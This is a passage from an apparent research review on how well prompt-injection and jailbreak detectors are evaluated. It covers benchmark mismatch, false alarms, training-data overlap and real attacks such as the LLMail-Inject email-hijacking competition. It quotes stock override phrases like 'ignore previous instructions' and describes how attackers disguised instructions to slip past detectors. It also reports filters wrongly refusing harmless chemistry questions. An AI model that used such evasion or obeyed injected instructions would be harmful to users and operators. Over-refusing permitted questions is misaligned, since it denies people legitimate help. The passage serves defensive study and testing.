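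These detectors' fragility is unsurprising given how little training data they had, but Akinrele and Gowda also tested a finished product, LLM Guard's injection scanner. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught none of the attacks in the set with the suspicious-looking harmless prompts, but more than any detector they compared it with on a more conventional set of injections.

Some detectors appear to fail because they are tested on prompts they weren't designed to detect. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI's v2 detector had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlaps with public data and a score of zero on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts, and treats this as evidence that the detector had memorised public prompts. The zero is probably not a sign of memorisation, because JBB-Behaviors, which is part of JailbreakBench, consists of undisguised harmful requests and harmless counterparts,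 with no injected instructions for an injection detector to find. In Fomin's tests, the same detector also missed every plain harmful request, though it flagged 100% of the password-extraction attempts and 73.6% of the jailbreaks.

In Fomin's tests, LlamaGuard, which Meta built to recognise harmful content, caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections.

### Testing detectors on what agents read

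In an AI agent, the detector checks each tool output before the agent reads it. A tool output may be a list of transactions, a calendar entry or a one-line confirmation, and few public prompt collections contain anything similar. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (October 2026) therefore tests fifteen released detectors on the tool outputs of two simulated agent environments. It compares the results with the detectors' scores on BIPIA, a widely used injection benchmark.

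One of the environments, AgentDojo, includes the sequence of tool calls that solves each legitimate task. The researcher ran these calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned. Nobody had planted an attack, so all 339 outputs, from 97 tasks, were certain to be harmless.

To obtain outputs with attacks, the researcher filled every place where AgentDojo allows an injection with one of its ready-made attacks and ran the same calls again. Any output that differed from the clean version had to contain an injection. Searching the outputs for the attack text failed when the researcher tried it. AgentDojo reformats long text when it prints a tool's output, so the search labelled every output carrying one of the attacks as harmless.

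The other environment is τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. It has no attacks, so the researcher added instructions from InjecAgent to product names, which a seller on an online marketplace could write, and again replayed the tool calls. This gave 1,533 harmless outputs and 584 with injections.

BIPIA's prompts are less like those an agent would receive. BIPIA inserts an instruction at the start, middle or end of an email, a table or an answer to a coding question.

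The table shows results for seven of the fifteen detectors. The detection rates use a separate threshold for each benchmark, set to give 1% false positives on that benchmark. The false-positive rates use each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | Detection: BIPIA | Detection: AgentDojo | Detection: τ-bench | False positives: AgentDojo | False positives: τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
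| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% | 66.9% |

PIGuard is by far the best detector on BIPIA but ranks thirteenth of the fifteen on AgentDojo. In 2025 Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively, relying on a comparison of nine open guardrails on BIPIA's email and table tasks.

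Kendall's rank correlation measures how well the ranking of detectors on one benchmark predicts their ranking on another. Two benchmarks agree on a pair of detectors if the same detector is better on both. The correlation is the number of pairs on which the benchmarks agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs, which is 105 here. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

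The correlation between detection rates on BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, so a team that used BIPIA to predict which of two detectors would do better on AgentDojo would have been right about half the time. The correlation between the two agent environments was 0.28, which means that about 64% of detector pairs ranked in the same order in both. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, for example, were among the top three in each environment. Neither correlation is statistically significant, but fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, so benchmark rankings could still be a weak guide.

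Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, found a related problem when choosing the safest of several language models. Choosing based on earlier data led to a higher rate of harmful outputs than choosing with hindsight. The difference was 0.3 to 3.0 points when the new requests resembled the old ones, and 4.5 to 11.3 points when they came from new categories.

False alarms were much more consistent. The correlation between false-positive rates in the two agent environments was 0.67, which would be very unlikely if they were unrelated. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns the message "Password updated.", and PIGuard gives it the maximum attack score of 1.00. If the application drops the outputs that PIGuard flags, the user's task fails even though there was no attack.

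A task usually involves several tool outputs, and a false alarm on any of them can stop the task. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

An operator could easily have discovered this by running the detector on harmless outputs from their own tools, which requires no attacks. Testing on ordinary writing would not have revealed it, since ProtectAI v2 flags only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages.

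Real web pages and database records are messier than these simulated ones, and formatting alone can greatly change a detector's results. When the researcher removed the field labels from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%. The attacks are also fixed texts, and an attacker who adapted them to a particular detector would lower its detection rate. Hiding the attacks in product names may have favoured some detectors. The exact percentages will therefore not carry over to a live product, but they show that a high score on BIPIA doesn't guarantee a good score elsewhere.

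### How training data explains the results

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so the researcher could search it for copies of the benchmarks. The data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs (emails, tables and code answers), with and without attacks. BIPIA divides its attack texts into a training half and a test half. The search found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half and none from the test half. The 95.1% in the table is calculated only from attacks in the test half.

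Training on one half of a benchmark and testing on the other is normal and legitimate, but it has the same weakness as cross-validation. Both halves came from the same process and sit in the same kinds of documents, so the 95.1% measures how PIGuard performs on data similar to its training data.

PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts and never inside a tool output. On τ-bench, where the researcher had hidden all 62 in product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine. Training on the exact words of an attack therefore did not help PIGuard detect it in an unfamiliar context.

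*Confidently Wrong* found the same kind of effect in ProtectAI's v2 detector by varying the text around an attack. The detector gave harmless-sounding injected instructions an average attack score of 0.007 when they were inside 600 characters of an ordinary document, and 0.600 when they were inside meaningless filler of the same length.

Horizon-Labs, by contrast, did best in both agent environments. Its developers trained it partly on five public datasets of instructions planted in documents and tool responses. The researcher searched these datasets and found no attacks from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent. Training a detector on the same kind of input as the test therefore seems to matter more than training it on the same attacks.

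This conclusion is based on only two detectors, because no others had published enough data to search. The search also finds only exact copies, so it would miss a reworded attack. Wolf Defender's good result is harder to interpret, because its training data is private and its developers report testing it on material derived from AgentDojo.

PIGuard may also have learned BIPIA's definition of an attack. Some of BIPIA's injections are instructions to do something harmless and unrelated to the user's task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, and no other approach shown in the comparison caught more than 39%. *Confidently Wrong* leaves similar items, such as instructions to recommend a book, out of its tests because a detector is arguably right to let them through. An operator who agrees would not count all of the other detectors' misses on BIPIA as failures.

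### Leaked prompts or harder prompts?

If old benchmarks favour detectors trained on similar data, one solution is to write new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are language models that companies have trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe. The test used 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones that Young wrote.

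Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored best on the public prompts, labelling 91.0% of them correctly. On the new prompts, its accuracy fell by 57.2 points to 33.8%. Accuracy fell by only 6.5 points for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and 9.9 points for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-1B. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts, and recommends judging guardrail models mainly by how well they generalise to new prompts.

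However, the two sets are not comparable. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that let everything through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, and this 31-point drop would come entirely from the different share of harmless prompts.

Young doesn't report results for the attacks alone, but the published totals are enough to estimate them. The table gives ranges because each model's results on the ten harmless new prompts are unknown.

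| Model | Correct, all public prompts | Correct, all new prompts | Attacks caught, public | Attacks caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop of 26 points nearly disappears, because it missed most attacks in both sets. Granite-Guardian also performed about the same on both, but it caught only half of the attacks and handled only 65.7% of harmless prompts correctly. A model can have a small gap because it performs poorly on both sets, so the gap is a poor way to choose a guardrail model. Qwen3Guard's drop is real and needs another explanation.

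One possibility is contamination, meaning that the test prompts were in the model's training data. The public jailbreaks had been online for some time, some dating from 2022 and 2023, so Alibaba could easily have trained on them. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove this.

The other possibility is that the new prompts are harder, and there is good evidence that they are. A typical public prompt asks for a script that hijacks someone's computer to mine cryptocurrency. Young wrote many of the new ones to sound like normal professional questions. One asks what processes a company has for detecting "subtle machinery degradation". In another, a customer whose grandmother has died asks for a refund after the return period. A third asks for standard safety advice about which household chemicals should never be mixed. This last prompt belongs to a category of borderline cases, and Young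 counted nearly all of them as prompts to block.

Young reports that annotators agreed closely on the labels, which shows that the labels are consistent. But many operators would want their chatbot to answer the question about chemicals, so some of the decisions counted as Qwen3Guard's errors on the new prompts may be correct.

A fairer test of contamination would use new prompts as blunt as the public ones. Qwen3Guard's score would fall on these too if it had memorised the public prompts, but would stay high if the difficulty of Young's prompts caused the drop. Young didn't run this test, but data on another detector, PIGuard, comes close. PIGuard caught 97.9% of BIPIA's injections when the test included attacks from its training data, and 95.1% when it included only new attacks of the same kind. Memorising particular attacks therefore added about three points at most, while PIGuard's detection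 rate on AgentDojo was 93 points lower. If guardrail models behave in the same way, removing leaked prompts from a benchmark, or writing more prompts in the same style, won't bring its scores much closer to performance on a live system.

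## How does the choice of harmless prompts change the false-alarm rate?

A detector's false-positive rate depends on the harmless inputs in the test, just as its detection rate depends on the attacks. Testers use three kinds of harmless input: general text, hard cases that resemble attacks, and samples of an application's own traffic.

Testing on general text, such as the everyday questions and instructions in public datasets, usually makes the false-alarm rate look too low. Few of these prompts mention passwords, system prompts or poisons, so a detector that reacts to such words alone rarely raises a false alarm.

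The false-alarm rate usually looks too high when testers pick harmless prompts that are likely to cause errors. XSTest and OR-Bench test whether models refuse questions that sound dangerous but aren't. NotInject tests injection detectors with harmless prompts that a language model wrote using words common in injections.

A recent sample of an application's own traffic has the right mixture of easy and hard prompts, but no labels. If the operator counts every alarm as false, any real attacks that trigger an alarm push the rate up. Removing everything suspicious first also removes many of the hard harmless prompts, which makes the rate too low.

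### A threshold for one kind of text, used on another

The harmless half of PromptShield, a benchmark Jacob and colleagues released in January 2025, is mostly general text. Part of it is chat from LMSYS-Chat-1M and similar sources, and the rest imitates the requests an application sends to a model, usually an instruction followed by some text to process. To keep jailbreaks out of the chat, the researchers dropped every LMSYS message that OpenAI's moderation tool scored above 1% for toxicity. This strict filter probably also removed harmless messages that sounded toxic, which would make the remaining chat easier to classify than real chat.

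Even so, Meta's PromptGuard did badly, flagging 2.9% of the harmless inputs and catching only 22.8% of the attacks at its default threshold. Meta had reported that it caught 71% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Jacob and colleagues doubt that any model provider would want a detector that blocks 3% of harmless use.

The gap between the two results can't be attributed to the harmless prompts alone, because the attacks also differed. PromptGuard's separate labels for injections and jailbreaks further complicate the comparison. Its injection label flagged even harmless inputs such as "hello!". After contacting the developers, Jacob and colleagues counted the jailbreak label as a detected injection.

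A second experiment isolates the effect of the harmless text. Jacob and colleagues trained two versions of their own detector, one with chat in its training data and one without. They set each version's threshold to flag 0.05% of harmless application requests, then ran it on harmless chat. The version trained without chat flagged 0.32% of the chat, more than six times the target, while the version trained with chat flagged 0.06%.

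However, adding chat to the training data lowered the detection rate on application requests from 70.9% to 53.7% at the same strict threshold. A developer whose application never receives ordinary chat would do better with the version trained without chat, even though that version flags too much of it.

### Hard cases from two sources

*PIDS-Bench* (September 2026) contains both general text and hard cases. Shire and Kim trained three injection detectors on public attacks and on general prompts that GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased. They tested the detectors on 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and model behaviour. They took 872 of these from three public datasets, filtered by topic, and had people write the other 600 in the style of injections.

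The table shows how often their best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, flagged each kind of harmless prompt. The detector's F1 score on the ordinary test data was 0.988.

| Harmless prompts | Number | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 1,848 | 1.2% |
| Security-related, from Dolly-15K | 68 | 4.7% |
| Security-related, from OpenAssistant | 140 | 18.3% |
| Security-related, from LMSYS-Chat-1M | 664 | 37.0% |
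| Written to resemble injections | 600 | 48.1% |

The false-alarm rate differs a lot between the three public sources, although Shire and Kim filtered them all for the same topics. One likely reason is that the detector was trained on paraphrases of other prompts from Dolly and OpenAssistant, but on nothing from LMSYS. Wording also matters, as the detector flagged 59.1% of the public prompts that contained phrases such as "act as a", compared with 24.7% of the others.

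Since LMSYS users sometimes attempt jailbreaks, some of these alarms could have been correct. Shire and Kim checked 200 of the hard prompts by hand and found three that were not clearly harmless. A second person labelled the same prompts without seeing the first labels and agreed on 199. Mislabelled attacks could therefore explain only a small part of the 37%.

A higher threshold barely helps, because the detector gave 32.1% of the hard prompts a score of at least 0.9 even though they are harmless. Shire and Kim tried every threhold on their three detectors, and none let a detector keep an F1 score of at least 0.95 while flagging 10% or less of the public hard prompts. The lowest share DeBERTa flagged while keeping that F1 score was 22.6%.

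Vocabulary alone can cause many false alarms. A simple list of suspicious phrases caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 22.9% of the hard harmless prompts. Another detector, based on TF-IDF, treated words such as "disregard" and "hidden" as strong signs of an attack. It gave a score of 0.85 to a request that a careful developer might make, for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking.

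Professional text can also cause false alarms without being about security. The TF-IDF detector flagged none of 250 harmless medical texts, but 25.2% of 250 from the European Court of Human Rights. It flagged 5.1% of harmless prompts in the general test, so a law firm that relied on that figure would expect too few false alarms.

The standard remedy for false alarms is to add hard harmless prompts to the training data. Shire and Kim added 419 that were similar in style to the ones people had written for the test. DeBERTa's false-positive rate on the written test prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but its rate on the public ones only fell from 31.4% to 31.0%. A developer who tested only on the written prompts would have thought the problem was solved. Adding more prompts of the same kind didn't help either. Shire and Kim did not try training on hard prompts from the public datasets.

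They say that neither hard set predicts how often a detector will raise false alarms in use, because that depends on how common similar prompts are in the application. If 1% of harmless traffic resembled the public hard prompts and the rest resembled the general ones, DeBERTa would flag about 1.5% of all harmless traffic. If the share were 20%, as it might be for a security company's chatbot, it would flag about 7%.

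### Clean twins of attacked conversations

In tests of AI agents, the harmless examples often come from the same runs as the attacks, which gives detectors another shortcut. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied linear probes that read an agent's internal activations just before it acts. Researchers usually train such probes on AgentDojo runs that contain an attack, labelling the moments just after the agent has read an injection as attacks and all other moments in those runs as harmless.

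The harmless moments therefore come at different points in the conversation and tend to follow shorter tool outputs. To test how much a detector could learn from such differences, Kale and Vishwanath built one that used no text, only seven numbers such as the step number and the length of the latest tool output. Its AUC in the usual test was still 0.96 to 0.98.

A fairer comparison pairs each attack with its clean twin, the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. In one banking task, for example, the agent opens a file containing a bill it has to pay. In the attacked run, the file also contains an order to send money to someone else. The seven-number detector's AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 when attacks were compared with their clean twins.

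Kale and Vishwanath also wrote look-alikes, which replace the attacker's order with a harmless notice about a meeting but keep its formatting. They tested probes on six open models, using applications from the probes' training data but mostly new tasks. At the default threshold, probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes.

Adding twins and look-alikes to the training data, along with the rest of the clean runs and some attacks without special formatting, cut these rates to 17% and 11%. The new probes also used a different classifier, but that classifier flagged 59% of the twins when trained on the old data, so most of the improvement came from the new examples. In applications missing from the training data, the rate on twins fell from 70% to 6%, but the new probes also caught fewer attacks without special formatting, flagging 58%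 at the default threshold compared with 95% for the old probes.

The 80% false-alarm rate is for clean twins, which come only from the points where attacks arrive. A probe that has learned to recognise those points is most likely to raise false alarms there. On normal tool outputs from the same applications, the old probes flagged 18% to 35%, depending on the model, so an operator shouldn't expect alarms on 80% of harmless tool outputs.

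To estimate the cost in operation, Kale and Vishwanath treated the AgentDojo runs as live traffic in which 1% of tool outputs carry an attack. The probe sends everything it flags to a slower second check. If D is the share of attacks that the probe flags and F is the share of normal outputs that it flags, the number of checks per million tool outputs is

10,000 D + 990,000 F.

At the default threshold, the old probes needed a median of 315,000 checks per million outputs and the new ones 74,000. At one second per check, that is about 88 hours of checking for the old probes and 21 for the new ones.

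A sensible operator would probably not use the default threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs from the training applications, the old probes needed about 20,000 checks and the new ones about 21,000. Most clean twins score below this strict threshold, so it hides most of the old probes' weakness. The new probes still caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the old probes, but most of this gain came from the new classifier, which caught 91% when trained on the old data.

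The simulation has two weak points. Its 1% attack rate is an assumption and, by the paper's own account, higher than estimates for web pages. Real tool outputs also contain many instructions meant for people, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. Kale and Vishwanath calculated that if half of all normal outputs contained such an instruction, the old probes would need 82,000 checks per million outputs at the strict threshold, and the new ones 73,000. The matched examples would therefore help only a little.

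### Thresholds tested on real email

Ordinary work email is full of instructions meant for people. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to hijack a simulated email assistant. Before the competition, the researchers set the assistant's detectors to flag fewer than 5% of harmless inputs, using an earlier test set and 300 synthetic emails. They then ran the detectors with the same settings on 1,000 real emails from the Enron archive, which were much longer than the synthetic ones and included forwarded threads, signatures and requests to send a report.

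| Defence | Enron emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Text classifier from Microsoft | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker, using the model Phi-3 | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker, using the model Phi-4 | 5.7% |
| Language model asked to look for injections | 5.0% |
| All of them, if any one flags the email | 10.0% |

(TaskTracker is a linear probe that compares a model's internal numbers before and after it reads the email.)

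The settings held up well, with only one defence slightly exceeding a 5% false-alarm rate. That is much better than Fomin's detector, which flagged 17.4% of Enron emails when it had not trained on them. It may have helped that the synthetic prompts were emails, but 5% is also a much easier target than the 1% or 0.1% that other researchers aim for.

The 10% false-alarm rate for the stacked defences is more worrying. If the defences made their mistakes independently, together they would flag about 14% of the emails, so they wrongly flagged the same emails more often than chance would predict. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider 10% too high for a live product without further adjustment. If an assistant summarised ten emails at a time, and false alarms were independent from one email to the next, about 65% of summaries would involve at least one false alarm.

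The Enron emails also predate AI assistants, so they can't show whether these defences would flag a colleague's email about prompts or chatbots, the kind of text that caused many false alarms in PIDS-Bench.

### A self-harm filter that met few real cases

A filter can perform worse than expected in use even when its false-positive rate improves. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, trained a self-harm detector on Reddit posts, with positive examples from a forum about suicide and harmless ones from a forum for teenagers. On held-out posts from the same two forums, the detector wrongly flagged 1.77% of harmless posts, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

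They then ran it on 20,000 prompts and answers from a company's internal language-model logs. The false-positive rate fell to 0.37%, but only 30% of the alarms were correct. The published percentages imply that the sample contained 89 real cases of self-harm content. The detector found 32 of them and raised 74 false alarms. Zhang and Ren say this kind of deterioration makes guardrails almost unusable because it causes so many false refusals.

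The teenagers' harmless posts were probably harder to tell apart from real cases than most of the company's logs were, since an unhappy post about school resembles a post about suicide more than a question about Python does. That would explain why the false-positive rate fell. A larger share of the alarms were false because real cases were so rare (the base-rate effect) and because the detector missed 57 of the 89.

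Zhang and Ren retrained the detector with false alarms collected from the logs and labelled by hand. The new version found 83 of the 89 cases and raised only 18 false alarms. This is more encouraging than the PIDS-Bench experiment, where training on specially written prompts did not improve results on public ones. An operator's own false alarms have the advantage of coming from the traffic the filter has to handle.

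The improvement may be somewhat overstated because the retraining and test examples came from the same logs. Zhang and Ren also kept only texts on which five annotators agreed unanimously. This made the labels more reliable but removed the ambiguous cases, where any filter is most likely to make mistakes.

### Refusals on live traffic

Anthropic has published refusal rates on live traffic for Constitutional Classifiers, its filters against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rate was 0.38% for the first system, from 2025, and 0.05% for its successor. Cunningham and colleagues measured the successor's rate in a shadow deployment, in which a filter processes real requests but its decisions don't affect users. They ran it on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026.

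The refusal rate counts every refusal, so nobody had to decide which ones were mistakes, but it still limits how high the false-positive rate can be. Even if every refusal was a mistake, the system wrongly refused only 0.05% of all queries. Almost all traffic is presumably harmless, so the share of harmless queries refused can't be much higher than 0.05%. This measurement is easy and useful for an operator that sees few attacks and has no labels.

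Most of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% may be due to differences in thresholds, training or traffic rather than to the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic.

Their results also allow a rare comparison between a public log, WildChat, and live traffic. They set the thresholds of the older design and a newer filter, which reads the model's answer together with the user's prompt, so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, the older design refused 0.073% and the newer filter 0.038%. The WildChat rate was higher than the live rate for both, but by different amounts, so an operator can't multiply a WildChat rate by a fixed number to get the live rate.

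A low average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the first system's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions from MMLU, a standard test of language models' general knowledge, and 26% of those from GPQA, a standard test with graduate-level questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes without letting more attacks through.

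False alarms on rare topics barely affect the overall refusal rate. If one query in 1,000 were a harmless advanced chemistry question and a filter refused 26% of these, the refusals would add only 0.026 percentage points to the rate across all traffic, but chemists would have about a quarter of their advanced questions blocked.

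## Do test attacks resemble the attacks that live systems meet?

An operator can compare harmless test prompts with its own traffic, because almost all of that traffic is harmless. Attacks are harder to check because they are rare, arrive without labels, and don't raise an alarm when a defence misses them. Testers therefore mostly use attacks from elsewhere, written by people whose aims and knowledge of the defence differed from those of real attackers.

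### Where testers get their attacks

The easiest way to produce test attacks is to use a template, a fixed sentence such as "ignore previous instructions" followed by the attacker's request. AgentDojo, BIPIA and InjecAgent rely on templates, and Abdelnabi and colleagues say such benchmarks typically contain 100 to 1,000 attacks. Anyone can rerun these attacks, but they were not written to beat a particular defence.

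Games produce more varied attacks, because players change their approach when an attempt fails. In Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera, players try to extract a secret from a chatbot's system prompt despite several filters. HackAPrompt players had to make a model abandon its task and print a phrase such as "I have been PWNED". Both goals are easy to score, but few criminals would care about making a model print a set phrase.

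People also post jailbreaks on Reddit and other forums, usually because the jailbreak worked on a real chatbot, or seemed to, so collected jailbreaks are more realistic than game entries in that respect. But a post doesn't show how many people used the jailbreak or what they wanted from it. Model developers can also read these forums, so a model may block an old jailbreak only because it was trained on that jailbreak.

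A company can also pay experts to attack its product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In Auto Mode, a classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks each of its actions. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the classifier, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

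### LLMail-Inject, a competition built like a product

The LLMail-Inject email competition was an attempt to collect more realistic attacks. In two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, of which 208,095 were distinct.

Each submission was an email to someone who uses an AI assistant. The simulated user asked the assistant to summarise recent emails or to answer a question about a topic, and the assistant read the attacker's email along with others. To win, a participant had to get through several stages:

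1. The email had to reach the model. In two of the four levels, a search tool had to pick it out of the user's mailbox first.
2. It had to get past the defence.
3. It had to make the assistant send an email that the user hadn't asked for.
4. That email had to go to the right address with the right content. In the hardest level, the content was a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox.

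The first round had 40 versions of this task, one for each combination of four levels, five defences and two models. One of the defences was a commercial Microsoft detector. Participants couldn't see the assistant's answers or its system prompt, and didn't know the exact name of its email tool. The scenario was also plausible, since Microsoft issued a security notice about an email-based injection in its Copilot assistant.

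In other ways the participants had an easier time than real attackers. The organisers told them how each defence worked and which stages each submission had passed, and they faced no penalty for failed attempts. Someone who sends hundreds of failed attacks to a real company risks getting caught. The attacks all had much the same goal, so they cover a narrow range of what an agent could do wrong.

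The organisers later replayed attacks from the competition on other models. The table compares the results with success rates on older benchmarks, most of which use templates. Meta SecAlign is a model that Meta trained specifically to resist injections.

| Model | Attack success, older benchmarks | Attack success, LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0–22% | 58% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | under 5% | 32% |
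| GPT-5 | at most 0.2% | 22.8% |

Human ingenuity probably explains part of the gap, but the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in what counts as success. When the organisers moved the attacks unchanged from email assistants to an agent that analyses data files, 37% still worked on GPT-4o.

### Injections on live web pages

Two groups searched the public web in 2026 for injections that people had published. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, analysed 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to separate instructions to machines from other text, such as tutorials about injections. They also searched two catalogues of internet-connected servers. In total, they confirmed 15,387 of 31,206 matches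 as injections.

Common Crawl alone contained 9,676 pages with confirmed injections, or about one page in 124,000. These pages came from only 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

Most of these injections do not look like attempted theft. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is a request for random numbers, and another is a request for a story. Around 4,000 injections are meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, around 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor is a bot, and around 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. In Common Crawl, site operators wrote 81% of the injections, and visitors added fewer than 2% through comments and similar features.

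In April 2026, Google published a similar search of Common Crawl. It looked for common injection phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches, and had people review the results. Most of the injections were harmless or commercial, such as pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, search promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number tried to steal data, and several sites carried commands to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. Google found few signs of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

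The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

Even the line between an attack and a harmless instruction is unclear on the web. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins an article on web injections by telling AI agents to treat the page as educational. That instruction is sensible, but like an injection, it comes from the web page rather than from the agent's user.

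The web injections are worded more like benchmark templates than like the best LLMail-Inject entries, partly because of how the researchers searched. Khodayari and colleagues report that 54 templates account for 95% of their injections, but a search for stock phrases will mostly find injections that contain them. Many successful emails in LLMail-Inject read like ordinary work messages, and neither search would find a web injection written in that style.

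Neither search covered email either. Outsiders can't scan private mailboxes, and a security notice about one vulnerable product doesn't show how often anyone exploits the flaw.

Nobody seems to have released a large, general collection of real attacks on live AI systems. The web injections come closest, but few of them are serious. Competition data is also incomplete. Abdelnabi and colleagues mention two other recent competitions on indirect injection. The organisers of one didn't release the attacks, and those of the other released only some of the lower-quality ones. Operators have logs of real attacks, but publishing them could expose customers and help other attackers. Even a complete set of logs would be hard to label, because an attack that got past the defence looks like normal use.

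### Why an attack count is not a harm count

An attack does damage only if the defence misses it, the model obeys it, and obeying it hurts someone. If N is the number of attacks, m the share that the defence misses, s the share of missed attacks that work, and h the average damage from one that works, the total damage is

N × m × s × h.

Counting injections on the web measures only N. To estimate how often models obey them, Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials with 13 models. The models obeyed at most 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the page kept more of its structure. Even when a model obeyed, the harm, h, was often close to zero. For example, an injection that makes a model output a list of random numbers is a nuisance at worst.

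A detector's miss rate doesn't show how many of the missed attacks would succeed. In *Confidently Wrong*, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 missed 56% of 210 injections. When the researcher gave the missed ones to a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, 44% of them worked. About 25% of the 210 injections therefore got past the detector and succeeded, less than half the miss rate.

The share of missed attacks that work, s, also depends on who wrote the attacks. Missed attacks worked about as often as caught ones in *Confidently Wrong*, but much less often in LLMail-Inject. The table shows approximate figures for the first round.

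| | Defence missed the email | Defence caught the email |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that reached this stage | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Made the assistant use the email tool | 7,200 (4.0%) | 34,000 (18.6%) |
| Also had the right address and content | 3,000 (1.7%) | 21,400 (11.7%) |

Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between avoiding detection and controlling the model, which would explain why the two studies differ. The injections in *Confidently Wrong* came from BIPIA, which wasn't designed to get past these detectors. LLMail-Inject participants were trying to avoid detection, and disguising an instruction may also make the model less likely to follow it. The studies may also differ because participants kept resubmitting small variations of an attack that worked on the model but that the detector caught. Either way, a team that assumes missed attacks work as often as caught ones could be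 badly wrong once attackers try to avoid its detector.

The success rate also depends on whether a tester counts attacks or attackers. Fewer than 1% of first-round submissions succeeded completely. But at the hardest level, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried to beat Microsoft's detector eventually did, and 17% beat all the defences combined. Across the levels, successful teams needed an average of 89 attempts before they first beat Microsoft's detector and 506 before they beat a language model asked to look for injections. The number of attempts varied enormously, but an attacker who can automate them and doesn't get blocked could manage either average.

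### Attackers respond to the defence

Attacks change when someone installs a defence. Attackers who fail give up or try something else, and those who succeed repeat what worked and may share it. So even a perfect sample of last month's attacks may not represent next month's.

The two rounds of LLMail-Inject give some idea of how quickly this can happen. Before the second round, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close paraphrases of first-round attacks. They later ran the same detectors on attacks from both rounds, using only attacks that had made the assistant use its email tool.

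| Detector | First-round attacks caught | Second-round attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's detector, first version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Microsoft's detector, updated | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Language model asked to look for injections | 99.4% | 96.5% |

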